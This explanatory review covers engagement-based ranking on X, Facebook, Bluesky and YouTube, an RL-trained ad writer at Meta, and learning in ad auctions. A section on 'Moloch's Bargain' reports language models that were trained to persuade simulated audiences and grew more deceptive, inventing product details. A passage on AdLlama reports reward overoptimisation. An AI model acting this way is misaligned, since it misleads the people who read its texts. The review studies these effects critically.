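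The researchers looked at posts by accounts that participants followed and estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. X's algorithm favoured posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and nature. The researchers compared these results with each user's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated.

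The values in posts from followed accounts correlated with users' own values at 0.302, so people mostly follow accounts that share their values. The values that the algorithm amplified correlated with users' own at −0.150. The figures differ by party and by type of engagement:

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
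| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People like and repost what they agree with. Replies are the exception, but they made up only 6.8% of engagement events. The code that Twitter released in 2023, however, weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At the maximum, if every other event counted as one like, replies would contribute 0.068 × 27 = 1.84 and everything else 0.93, so replies would make up about two thirds of the total weight. With the weights reported for 2026, which count a reply as ten likes, their share would still be about 42%.

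Epstein and colleagues propose that this creates a loop. A user replies angrily to a post, the model predicts more replies to similar posts, the feed shows more of them, and the user gets more chances to reply. They suggest that Democrats are more exposed to the loop because they reply to more content that clashes with their values.

The evidence for the loop is much weaker than the evidence for the misalignment. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the study was observational. Nobody varied the weight on replies or persuaded some users to stop replying, and the paper says future work must test the mechanism causally. The personal engagement data are also sparse, with 961 events from 149 participants. If the 6.8% refers to those events, the correlations for replies are based on only about 65 replies.

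The partisan gap may not depend on a reply loop. The amplification estimates appear to be averages over all participants. If so, a ranker that promoted tradition and security over care and nature for everyone would match Republicans' stated values better than Democrats', even if it learned nothing from any individual's replies. A replication found the same gap, with −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans, but it can't distinguish between these explanations either.

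Some accounts of the study make stronger claims than the paper. In their own article for The Conversation, which Stuff republished, the researchers call the heavy weighting of replies "the smoking gun". Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the figures for likes and reposts contradict this.

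X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded to the study on August 18, 2026, writing "This is no longer true" in a post that Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduced. He said that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts that provoke anger), and that X had known angry replies brought people more of it. In July, X therefore gave the predictor a 15-fold boost for posts by friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

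Bier published no data with this claim, and the company did not answer 404 Media. Still, his post is the best evidence so far that the loop existed, since he had an interest in denying it. The remedy is indirect, because an angry reply to a stranger still counts in the post's favour, and the post just faces more competition from friends' posts. If the boost simply multiplies the reply term, then under the reported weights a 1% chance of a reply adds 0.75 to the score of a friend's post instead of 0.05, while a 3% chance adds only 0.15 to a stranger's. A quarrel with a friend would also count for 15 times as much as before.

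### What users say they want to see

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

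Tweets picked by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, people rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 higher overall, but its political choices 0.18 lower. Twitter had found in internal tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service, so for political tweets at least, higher engagement came with lower stated preference.

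Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side as before. A ranker trained on stated preferences might therefore calm people down by showing them fewer tweets from their opponents. The pool of tweets was very small, though, and Twitter's algorithm had chosen about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side to promote.

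In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds according to the values they wanted to see. The order of posts in these feeds had no correlation with the order in X's engagement feed.

An audit like that by Milli and colleagues compares ranked and chronological feeds at one moment, so it is good at separating what the algorithm adds from what users choose by following accounts. But earlier rankings partly shaped whom users follow, as the X experiment found. If the algorithm had already led people to angrier accounts, the chronological feed was angrier too, and the audit understates the algorithm's total effect. The audit also measured users' feelings right after they read each tweet, so it gives no evidence on whether those feelings last.

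### Moving hostile posts down

Switching to a chronological feed removes posts from strangers, brings back news and reorders everything else. If only a few of these changes affect how people feel about the other party, their effect may be hard to detect. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), therefore targeted only the posts they suspected of affecting those feelings. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts in X's feed that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes, and moved those posts up or down.

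The experiment lasted ten days in the weeks before the 2024 US election. Moving the posts shifted the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer". In an article republished by Brewminate, the researchers reported that people who saw fewer such posts felt warmer towards the other party and had fewer negative emotions while scrolling. They also reported that the effects were similar for both parties' supporters.

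In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested whether such an effect lasts. From September 2024 to February 2025, they used a browser extension to change the feeds of people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. They assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five altered feeds. Two moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity or compassion, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged party stereotypes and the other with posts likely to appeal to both sides. The fifth added news from a range of credible sources.

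Together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, including a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the thermometer gap. The gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so this small fall equals about two and a half years of growth. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People also reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

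The polarisation result is only just significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes, three of which showed an effect. With ten outcomes, chance alone would produce about one significant result in every two experiments. The earlier finding by Piccardi and colleagues makes a fluke less likely, because it went in the same direction with different changes.

These results are consistent with the null result on polarisation from the X experiment. The P value Gauthier and colleagues report for switching the algorithm on implies a margin of error of about 0.035 standard deviations. An effect as large as the one Stray and colleagues found would fall within that margin, although the two studies used somewhat different indexes.

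A platform's own ranker can also keep adapting to users' behavior while a browser extension changes their feeds. The platform still chose the 30 to 50 posts that Stray and colleagues' extension worked on, and presumably still logged how people responded to them. If participants liked more conciliatory posts over the six months, the platform's ranker could have started showing them more of these posts. The final estimate includes any such effect but can't separate it from the extension's direct effect.

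### A feed whose code the researchers wrote

In all of these studies, the platform could change its algorithm partway through without telling anyone. A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University avoided this by using Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For their 2026 Nature paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, they randomly gave 2,000 US users one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them chronologically. The third gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts, and more to posts likely to start a constructive discussion.

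According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election. The growth could reflect a feedback loop, but an election also gives people more to be outraged about, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

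People on the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also became worse at judging what others thought of toxic posts, though the two university accounts differ on the direction of the error. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, while Kellogg Insight reports that users overestimated this. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with Brady's explanation that toxic posts attract visible pushback.

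The engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. If a user's behaviour stays the same, it gives the ranker no new signal to change that user's feed. A feedback loop could still run through other people, because a small group of very active users produces most of the engagement with extreme posts, and an engagement ranker spreads the posts that this group reacts to.

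Referees who reviewed the plan for Brady's study raised concerns that bear on this null result. The plan required participants to log in twice a day and to post, like or share something at least once. If the final study kept that rule, participants were paid for some of the recorded engagement, and the feed may have had little effect on it. One referee also objected that the planned study could detect only effects of about 0.10 standard deviations or larger, when known effects of feeds on attitudes are usually much smaller. Another noted that participants would use new, anonymous accounts without their friends, family or colleagues. That objection may not apply to the final study, because Northwestern University describes its participants as active Bluesky users.

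### Bots and YouTube's "rabbit holes"

Critics long claimed that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers step by step to extreme videos. Researchers can test this with bots, programs that play videos according to a fixed rule and record what YouTube recommends next. Because the bot's behaviour never changes, any drift in the recommendations must come from YouTube. But a bot with fixed behaviour can't show whether a person would choose the recommended videos or come to like them. Testing that requires changing the recommendations that real viewers get, and such an experiment covers only the days or weeks that it runs.

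The research has mostly gone against the claim. Milli and colleagues note that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many sought them out. Gauthier and colleagues report that studies of YouTube and Google Search found little evidence of filter bubbles. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists three common misperceptions, including the belief that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content.

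However, a subscription is weaker evidence of independent choice than it seems, because YouTube may have recommended the channel in the first place. Counting later visits as the viewer's own choice would then ignore the recommender's influence. Separating the two requires a record of how each viewer first found the channel.

### From single users to the whole platform

Apart from the larger study run with Meta, the field experiments on X, Facebook and Bluesky changed the feeds of a few thousand people at most. That hardly alters the logs that train a ranker for millions, so the model stays practically the same. These experiments can therefore detect a feedback loop that runs through a person's own follows and history, but not one in which the ranker changes the behaviour of a whole population and then retrains on it.

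These experiments also miss most effects between users. If participants on the algorithm repost more activist content, some of it may reach participants in the chronological group, which makes the two groups more alike and the measured effect too small. People who write posts also have no reason to change their style for a few thousand readers. For this reason, Milli and colleagues argue, the Meta experiment could not detect any influence the algorithm had by changing what people post. Stray and colleagues expect that polarisation would fall further if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone, partly because creators would adapt, but their experiment could not test this.

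An operator could measure more of the feedback loop by assigning whole communities to different rankers and training each ranker only on data from its own communities. If differences between communities with different rankers grew with each round of retraining, that would be evidence of a feedback loop through the model.

One experiment on Reddit tested how a change in users' behaviour alters a ranking. *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* describes how a discussion group for world news encouraged readers to fact-check articles from often-inaccurate sources. The researcher and the group's members predicted that this could backfire, since more comments might lead Reddit's algorithm to promote the articles. Instead, the articles ranked lower than those in the control group, low enough that most readers would not see them.

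The likely reason is that the articles also received lower scores (upvotes minus downvotes), which Reddit's ranking relied on heavily. Readers who distrusted an article could push it down the page by downvoting it, whereas on X, according to Bier, readers who argued with a post were shown more posts like it.

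## How creators and ad writers adapt to click-based ranking

The posts in a feed can change even if the ranker and its users stay the same, because creators copy the posts that do well and stop making the ones that don't. Suppose a fixed ranker shows each angry headline 1.5 times as often as each calm one, because angry headlines get more clicks. Each week, writers divide their new headlines between the two styles in proportion to the showings each style got the week before. If the styles start out equally common, angry headlines make up 60% of the pool after one week, 69% after two and 88% after five.

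Some of this shift can happen through selection among creators, without any copying. If writers of calm headlines give up because few people see their work, the share of angry headlines rises even though no writer has changed style.

### A game between creators

Real creators also consider what a post costs to make and how much readers will put up with. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model this as a game. Each creator makes one post and decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into gaming tricks, such as a sensational headline. Both increase engagement, but tricks are cheaper for the creator and unpleasant for the user. In one version of the model,

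engagement = quality + tricks

user's benefit = quality − tricks ÷ *t* + α

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks.

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the benefit of a post made with no effort, and γ, which is below 1, is the cost of tricks relative to quality. Users ignore any post whose benefit to them is negative. The ranker shows each user the most engaging of the remaining posts, and that post's creator earns 1.

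When *t* and α both equal 1, users accept up to 1 unit of tricks in a post of zero quality and up to 1.3 units in a post of quality 0.3, so they tolerate more clickbait in better posts. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users are equally tolerant and tricks take effort, posts with more tricks are at least as high in quality as posts with fewer.

They then study the equilibrium, where no creator could earn more by changing only their own strategy. With two creators and the values above, the model gives these averages for the post the user sees:

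| Ranking rule | Quality | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, tricks free (γ = 0) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, tricks at half the cost of quality (γ = 0.5) | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Quality alone | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random choice | 0 | 1 |

Making tricks more expensive lowers quality, because no creator will spend more than the 1 they can earn, and creators who have to match their rivals' tricks have less left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing a platform's ranking formula may improve the quality of what people consume, since it makes gaming cheaper. But in this example the user gains nothing from the extra quality, because when tricks are free, creators add them until the user's benefit is zero.

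In the paper's model, engagement ranking produces better posts than random choice but leaves the user worse off. The paper proves this harm to the user whenever users are equally tolerant and α is positive. Random choice does well partly because the model has no topics, so a random post can't be about something the user doesn't care about.

The results change when users differ in tolerance. Creators may then each target one group and put in less effort because their audience is smaller. In one construction with *N* very different groups and tricks that take no effort, average quality is at most 1/*N* under engagement ranking but stays at two thirds under quality ranking. With enough groups, engagement ranking can produce less engagement than quality ranking. But in a version of the model based on watch time, engagement ranking can leave users better off than random choice if there are two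 groups with fairly similar tolerance.

The model assumes that users can judge a post before they consume it, which fits clickbait poorly because people discover its quality only after clicking. Immorlica and colleagues also tested the link between quality and tricks on tweets collected by Milli and colleagues, using likes to measure quality and the author's anger to measure tricks. The rank correlation was 0.13 in the algorithmic feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support for the link because likes are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the two would correlate even if angry tweets were no better than others.

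### Why creators specialise

Users differ in taste as well as in tolerance. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022) models users and posts as vectors. Each user sees the post whose vector has the largest dot product with their own. X also uses the dot product to retrieve posts. Each creator tries to maximize the number of users they win minus the cost of production.

Suppose half the users care only about depth and half only about humour, and a post with depth *a* and humour *b* takes *a*² + *b*² units of effort. A generalist who makes a post with 0.7 of each uses 0.98 units. A rival who makes a post with a depth of 0.8 and no humour uses only 0.64 units and wins every user who cares about depth. The generalist then has little reason to keep putting effort into depth, and the two creators end up serving different users.

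The paper finds that specialisation can let creators profit in equilibrium because it reduces competition between them. Dividing the audience has a similar effect in the clickbait game, where it lowers quality. A ranker that matches people to posts more precisely could therefore increase variety but reduce the pressure on each creator to improve.

### Newspapers and changes to Facebook's feed

Two studies compare newspapers' online output with their print editions, which Facebook doesn't rank. The working paper *Platforms as Editors* (Shen 2025) matches print and online headlines for the same articles in eleven US newspapers. It measures political slant using phrases that members of Congress from one party use more than those from the other. The online version of one New York Times headline referred to a plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" and counted as slanted. The print version said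 "Dismantling the Care Act" and counted as neutral.

On July 19, 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content. Before then, each additional point of slant in a print headline was associated with 0.71 more points of difference between the print and online versions. In the three weeks afterwards, this fell to 0.41. Emotional tone and the number of posts did not change noticeably. Average views per post fell by about a quarter, but engagement per view stayed about the same, which suggests that views fell because of the algorithm rather than a change in readers.

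Shen's explanation is that editors had less to gain from rewriting headlines for Facebook. Online headlines followed print more closely, but they didn't necessarily become more neutral, because a strongly slanted print headline kept more of its slant online than before.

The comparison accounts for news that affects all stories on a given day, but not for events that change only how editors handle political stories. Tests on other dates found no similar effect, which makes a coincidence less likely. But the study covers only eleven newspapers, so its margins of error may be too small. Shen also estimates that removing the algorithm's preference for slant would eliminate about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online. That figure comes from a model of readers, editors and the algorithm, so it depends on much stronger assumptions than the headline comparison does.

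Facebook's earlier feed updates, in December 2013 and August 2014, favoured high-quality news and had a more welcome effect. Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, used German newspapers' print editions to estimate what the newspapers would have posted without the updates. They found that the updates led them to post about 30% more substantive political news on Facebook, with a wider mix of political viewpoints within each newspaper.

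Both studies measure how newspapers presented or selected stories for Facebook, so they don't show that reporters covered different events. Newspapers employ people to follow such changes (the New York Times appointed its first social media editor in 2009), so an individual creator may respond more slowly or in other ways.

### Ad text trained on clicks

A language model can also learn to write for the ranker. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Meta tested with its advertisers. An advertiser writes an ad, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run.

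Meta already had records of ads for which advertisers had tried several human-written texts with the same image and audience. The researchers turned these into about 7 million pairs and trained a reward model to give the text with the higher CTR a higher score, *r*:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model, AdLlama, to write ads that scored well, penalizing it for long texts and for moving too far from the original model.

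The reward model picked the better text in only about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the click data probably explains part of this. The researchers required at least 2,000 showings per text, but with 2,000 showings each, texts with true CTRs of 3.1% and 3.3% would come out in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Because of the reward model's errors, its scores kept rising during training even after the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers therefore used a second reward model and human judges to pick an earlier version of the ad-writing model.

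For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised advertisers' click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1% to 13%, so the test is good evidence that AdLlama helped, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations for about the same number of ads. This gave Meta's delivery system, which favours the variations that perform best, more texts to choose from. Some of the gain may come from this wider choice instead of better writing, and the test can't separate the two.

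All the researchers were current or former Meta employees. They compared AdLlama with another language model, not with ads that people wrote unaided. They used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are rarer and noisier. They trained AdLlama only once, on past ads, so it did not learn from responses to its own texts.

### Language models competing for an audience

Buyers click on an ad before they can find out whether it is true, so training on clicks may reward false claims. The Meta test did not measure this, but El and Zou (2025) did in *Moloch's Bargain*, using simulated audiences. They trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different biographies, who compared two texts at a time and chose one.

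In one training method, the models learned to imitate the texts that most of the audience preferred. In another, called text feedback, they also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate language model then checked the texts for false or misleading claims. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading texts before training | Misleading texts after |
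|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. The simulated customers could not check such details, so inventing them could only help.

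The abstract makes the pattern look neater than it is. It pairs a 4.9% gain in votes from Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen. The 188.6% increase it reports in social media disinformation is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. Some of the other changes are small enough to be noise. For Llama's sales pitches, three checks of the untrained model's texts gave rates from 1.8% to 2.5%, and that gap is wider than the change after training.

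El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of by biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign statements again became more common on average, but election disinformation did not.

The gain in persuasion carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons. They chose the description that would make them more likely to buy, so the result doesn't show how they would react if they discovered a false claim. Real customers can return products and leave bad reviews, and El and Zou acknowledge that human feedback might reduce the problem.

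### Copying, selection and training

A phrase that attracts clicks can spread because people copy it, because a delivery system selects it, or because training makes a language model more likely to write it. People can use information that isn't in any click log, such as an announcement, a rival's posts or what readers say annoyed them. The newspapers in Shen's study adjusted within weeks. People can also misjudge why a post did well and copy the wrong part of it.

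A delivery system that chooses among finished ads needs only their click counts. It can adapt within hours if traffic is heavy, but it would need to show each ad roughly 120,000 times to reliably distinguish a click-through rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3%. It also can't show an ad that nobody has submitted.

Gradient training, the method behind AdLlama, combines evidence from many ads. A language model trained this way can use what it learned from other products' ads to write new text. AdLlama did not change during its ten-week test, so it adapted more slowly than the delivery system that selected among its texts. But when an operator replaces such a model, the suggestions change for every advertiser at once.

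These processes also affect one another. AdLlama's training data came from people who were already trying to attract clicks. Meta's delivery system had probably started showing the weakest texts less before they reached the 2,000 showings needed for inclusion, so the reward model's training data may have included few clear failures. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues suggest training later versions on the performance of the model's own ads. Advertisers would still choose which texts to run, but the model would increasingly learn from responses to its own writing.

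## Auctions that learn click rates and prices from their own bidders

An ad auction sells ad space and also collects data, because only the winning ad gets responses that can update its predicted click-through rate (CTR). Bidding truthfully is best in a single auction for one slot, but it may be worth paying extra for a win that also produces data.

Suppose the owner of a new ad values a click at $1.00, and the ad's true click rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The operator therefore uses 3%, and a truthful bid scores $30 per thousand showings. If the best rival always scores $35, the truthful bidder loses every auction and the true rate stays unknown. A bid of $1.20 would score $36 and win. The owner would pay about $1.17 per click and lose $0.50 on average over 100 showings. If those showings reveal a rate of 1%, the owner stops overbidding. If they reveal 5%, a truthful bid now scores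 $50, and the next thousand showings bring 50 clicks at $0.70 each, a profit of $15. Overbidding at first is therefore worthwhile, because the owner risks an average loss of $0.50 for an even chance of a $15 profit.

Li, Mahdian and McAfee, in *Value of Learning in Sponsored Search Auctions*, call the extra amount in the bid the advertiser's "value of learning". They show that if the operator does no exploration of its own, the advertiser's best bid is

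*v* + (δ ÷ λ) × Δ,

where *v* is the value of a click, λ is the current estimate of the CTR, and δ discounts future auctions. Δ is the increase in the advertiser's expected future profit from seeing how users respond to one more showing. They prove that Δ is never negative, which isn't obvious, because the operator sees the same response and can use it to price the ad more accurately. The proof treats rival bids as random draws that don't react to anything the advertiser does.

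In the game-theory model from *Learning in Online Advertising*, a new advertiser bids high at first, sometimes above its value. A strong established advertiser raises its bid to stop the operator from learning about the newcomer, while a weak one lowers its bid to help the operator learn. Such bidding can also hurt users, since advertisers can push irrelevant ads up the page by temporarily raising their bids, as Bottou and colleagues note.

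An operator that explores leaves advertisers with less reason to overbid. Li and colleagues propose scoring each ad by

bid × (estimated CTR + *C* × √(estimated CTR ÷ *E*)),

where *E* is the number of past showings, adjusted for position, and *C* sets the amount of exploration. With *C* = 1 and an estimated CTR of 2%, the bonus is 1.4 percentage points after 100 showings and 0.14 points after 10,000. The new ad in the example could then win without overbidding.

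### The price of truthfulness

Exploration alone doesn't guarantee that truthful bidding is best over a whole series of auctions. Two papers worked out how much that guarantee adds to regret, the total shortfall over *T* rounds compared with an auction that knew every CTR from the start. *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) measures the shortfall in the value of clicks to advertisers, and *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions* (Devanur and Kakade, 2009) measures it in the operator's revenue.

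Over *T* rounds, the regret of a good bandit method grows like *T*^(1/2) if bidders are assumed to be honest, and like *T*^(2/3) if the auction has to make honesty their best strategy. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would give a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000, in units of the most a single round could be worth. Devanur and Kakade call this ratio, *T*^(1/6), the "price of truthfulness".

The difficulty is working out payments. For truthful bidding to be an advertiser's best strategy, the operator has to charge the advertiser according to how many clicks its ad would have received with lower bids. Suppose ad A wins the first round, and the user's response decides which ad leads in later rounds. With a lower bid, A would have lost the first round to ad B, and the response to B would have decided the later rounds instead. Because the operator never showed B in the first round, it can't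 tell how many clicks A would have received, or what A's advertiser should pay.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that a truthful auction with two advertisers must keep learning separate from selling. If a click in a round can affect later choices, the bids must not affect which ad appears in that round.

A simple auction meets this condition. For the first τ rounds, the operator shows every ad in turn for free, regardless of bids. It then fixes its click-rate estimates and runs ordinary second-price auctions for the remaining rounds. Advertisers can't improve their estimates by bidding more, because bids play no part in the free rounds. Giving away those rounds costs about τ in lost sales. The resulting estimates have errors of about 1/√τ, which cost about *T*/√τ over the remaining rounds. The two costs balance when τ is about *T*^(2/3), or 10,000 free rounds in a million. An ordinary bandit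 does better because it keeps learning from the rounds it sells.

Both papers prove that no auction of the kind they study can improve much on this rate, but they define truthfulness very strictly. Bidding one's value must be the best choice whatever the others bid and whichever users click. The proofs also assume one slot per round, CTRs that never change, and an auction whose winner stays the same if every bid doubles. Devanur and Kakade's lower bound assumes that the operator sells every showing. Babaioff and colleagues' bound covers more than two advertisers only in auctions where a change in one advertiser's bid can't move a showing from one rival to another.

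### Ways to avoid the cost

An auction can avoid this extra regret by randomising payments. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) describes an auction that occasionally replaces a bid with a lower one and gives that advertiser a large rebate. This makes payments correct on average without rerunning the auction with different bids. Truthful bidding is the best strategy on average over the auction's own random draws, and regret returns to about *T*^(1/2). But payments vary a great deal. An advertiser due a $1 discount might instead have a 1% chance of getting $100. The operator can make payments steadier only by accepting worse performance.

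Another option is to require truthfulness only within each round, which is enough if advertisers don't plan ahead. *Online Learning in Contextual Second-Price Pay-Per-Click Auctions* (2023) takes this approach and calls a fixed learning phase impractical, particularly when the right ad depends on a user's query and queries keep changing.

*Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Liaw and Zhou, 2023) studies an auction that scores each ad by its bid times an optimistic estimate of its click-through rate (CTR), with a larger margin for ads that have had few showings. Regret is the revenue the auction loses compared with one that used the true CTRs. If advertisers care only about the current round, regret over *T* rounds grows like *T*^(1/2) in the worst case. If their values also stay fixed and one ad is clearly the best, regret is negative, so the auction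 earns more than it would with the true CTRs. This happens because the best ad soon gets nearly all the showings, so the runner-up's CTR estimate stays too high, which raises the price the winner pays.

Feng and colleagues get a similar result with advertisers who do plan ahead, again if values are fixed and one ad clearly leads. The operator shows the ads in turn for free and stops as soon as it can identify the leader from the data. The earlier results, by contrast, have to cover the worst case, in which two ads may be too similar in quality to tell apart easily.

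### When a new ad's estimate raises another ad's price

Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili (2025), in *Auctions Meet Bandits*, looked for these effects in the sponsored search slot of a large Asian app store. Advertisers there pay only when a user installs the app, so the auction learns install rates instead of click rates. It uses Thompson sampling and starts every new ad with an estimated install rate of 10%, weighted as if it came from ten showings, although the median new ad's true rate is about 0.13%.

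Such generous estimates get new ads shown, but they also raise prices. Suppose an established app bids $2.00 an install and has an install rate of 2%, for a score of $40 per thousand showings. If the runner-up scores $16, the established app pays $0.80 an install. If a new app then enters with a bid of $0.30 and an initial estimated install rate of 10%, it scores $30, so the established app still wins but pays $1.50. At a realistic rate of 0.13%, the new app would have scored $0.39 and the price would have stayed at $0.80.

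Rashid and colleagues estimated advertisers' values and install rates, then simulated the auctions for 1,800 search terms with different initial estimates of the install rate. An initial estimate of 0.2% produced the most total value. Revenue was highest at 10%, the top of the range in the main analysis, where it was about 32% higher than at 0.2%. Most of this gain came from auctions in which a new ad finished second. The gain was largest for search terms with one dominant advertiser, where the runner-up would otherwise be far behind. A method with optimistic estimates, like the one Feng and colleagues analysed, increased revenue by about another 25%.

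An established advertiser could respond by deliberately losing a few auctions. The new ad would then appear, get few installs and drop in the ranking, and the price would fall. Rashid and colleagues found little sign of this. For 93.6% of the pairs of a search term and an established advertiser, the model that best fitted the bids was one in which the advertiser gave no weight to future auctions. Even when the simulated advertisers were extremely patient, revenue rose with the initial estimate, and at the highest estimate it was only about 9% lower than with short-sighted bidders. A strong new bidder arrived about once every 70 auctions, so a price cut obtained by losing on purpose didn't last.

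This suggests that an operator whose advertisers behave like these can do without the strict guarantee and its drawbacks. But the evidence is about established advertisers, and new ones have the strongest incentive to overbid for data. The store gives new ads so much exposure that their advertisers have little need to overbid, so its data can't show how they would bid in an auction that gave new ads less exposure.

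Exploration can also reduce revenue, at least at first. *Cold Start to Improve Market Thickness on Online Advertising Platforms* reports that a method for introducing new ads raised their success rate by 61.62%, lowered short-term revenue by 0.717% and raised long-term revenue by at least 5.35%. In simulations, however, Li and colleagues found higher revenue even in the short term. The balance probably depends on where the favoured ads finish in the auction, because a weak ad that wins takes a showing from a better one, while one that comes second only raises the price the winner pays.

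For this reason, Rashid and colleagues describe the initial estimate as an implicit pricing tool. They suggest regulators might treat a very high estimate as an "abuse of the learning process" and require operators to disclose more about how they set it.

### Reserve prices learned from bids

A reserve price raises the winner's payment more directly, and an operator can calculate it from past bids. If bids for a showing are spread evenly between $0 and $1 and reflect true values, a lone bidder will meet a reserve of *r* dollars with probability 1 − *r*. Average revenue is therefore *r* × (1 − *r*), which is highest at a reserve of $0.50. The same reserve is best with two such bidders, raising average revenue from about $0.33 to $0.42. The operator gains when only one bid is above $0.50 and loses the sale when both are below it.

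The calculation relies on bids that reveal what bidders value a showing at, but bidders who know that their bids determine future reserves have a reason to hide their values. For example, a buyer who values a showing at $1.00 faces a reserve of $0.50 today and has no rivals. The seller will raise the reserve to $0.80 tomorrow if the buyer accepts and lower it to $0.20 if the buyer refuses.

| Choice today | Gain today | Reserve tomorrow | Gain tomorrow | Buyer's total gain | Seller's revenue |
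|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | $0.50 | $0.80 | $0.20 | $0.70 | $1.30 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0.20 | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.20 |

The buyer gains ten cents by refusing a good offer, and the seller loses $1.10. But if the buyer is impatient and counts tomorrow's gains at 80% of their value, buying is worth $0.66 and refusing $0.64. Refusing is better only if the buyer counts those gains at more than about 83%.

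Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed study a longer version of this contest in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013), where a seller names a price to the same buyer round after round. If the buyer cares more about the present than about the far future, the seller can learn prices so that its average loss per round, compared with what a truthful buyer would have paid, shrinks towards zero. They also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary, because a fully patient buyer can keep misleading the seller. The assumption fits ad auctions poorly, since an advertiser that bids thousands of times a day has little reason to prefer one auction to the next.

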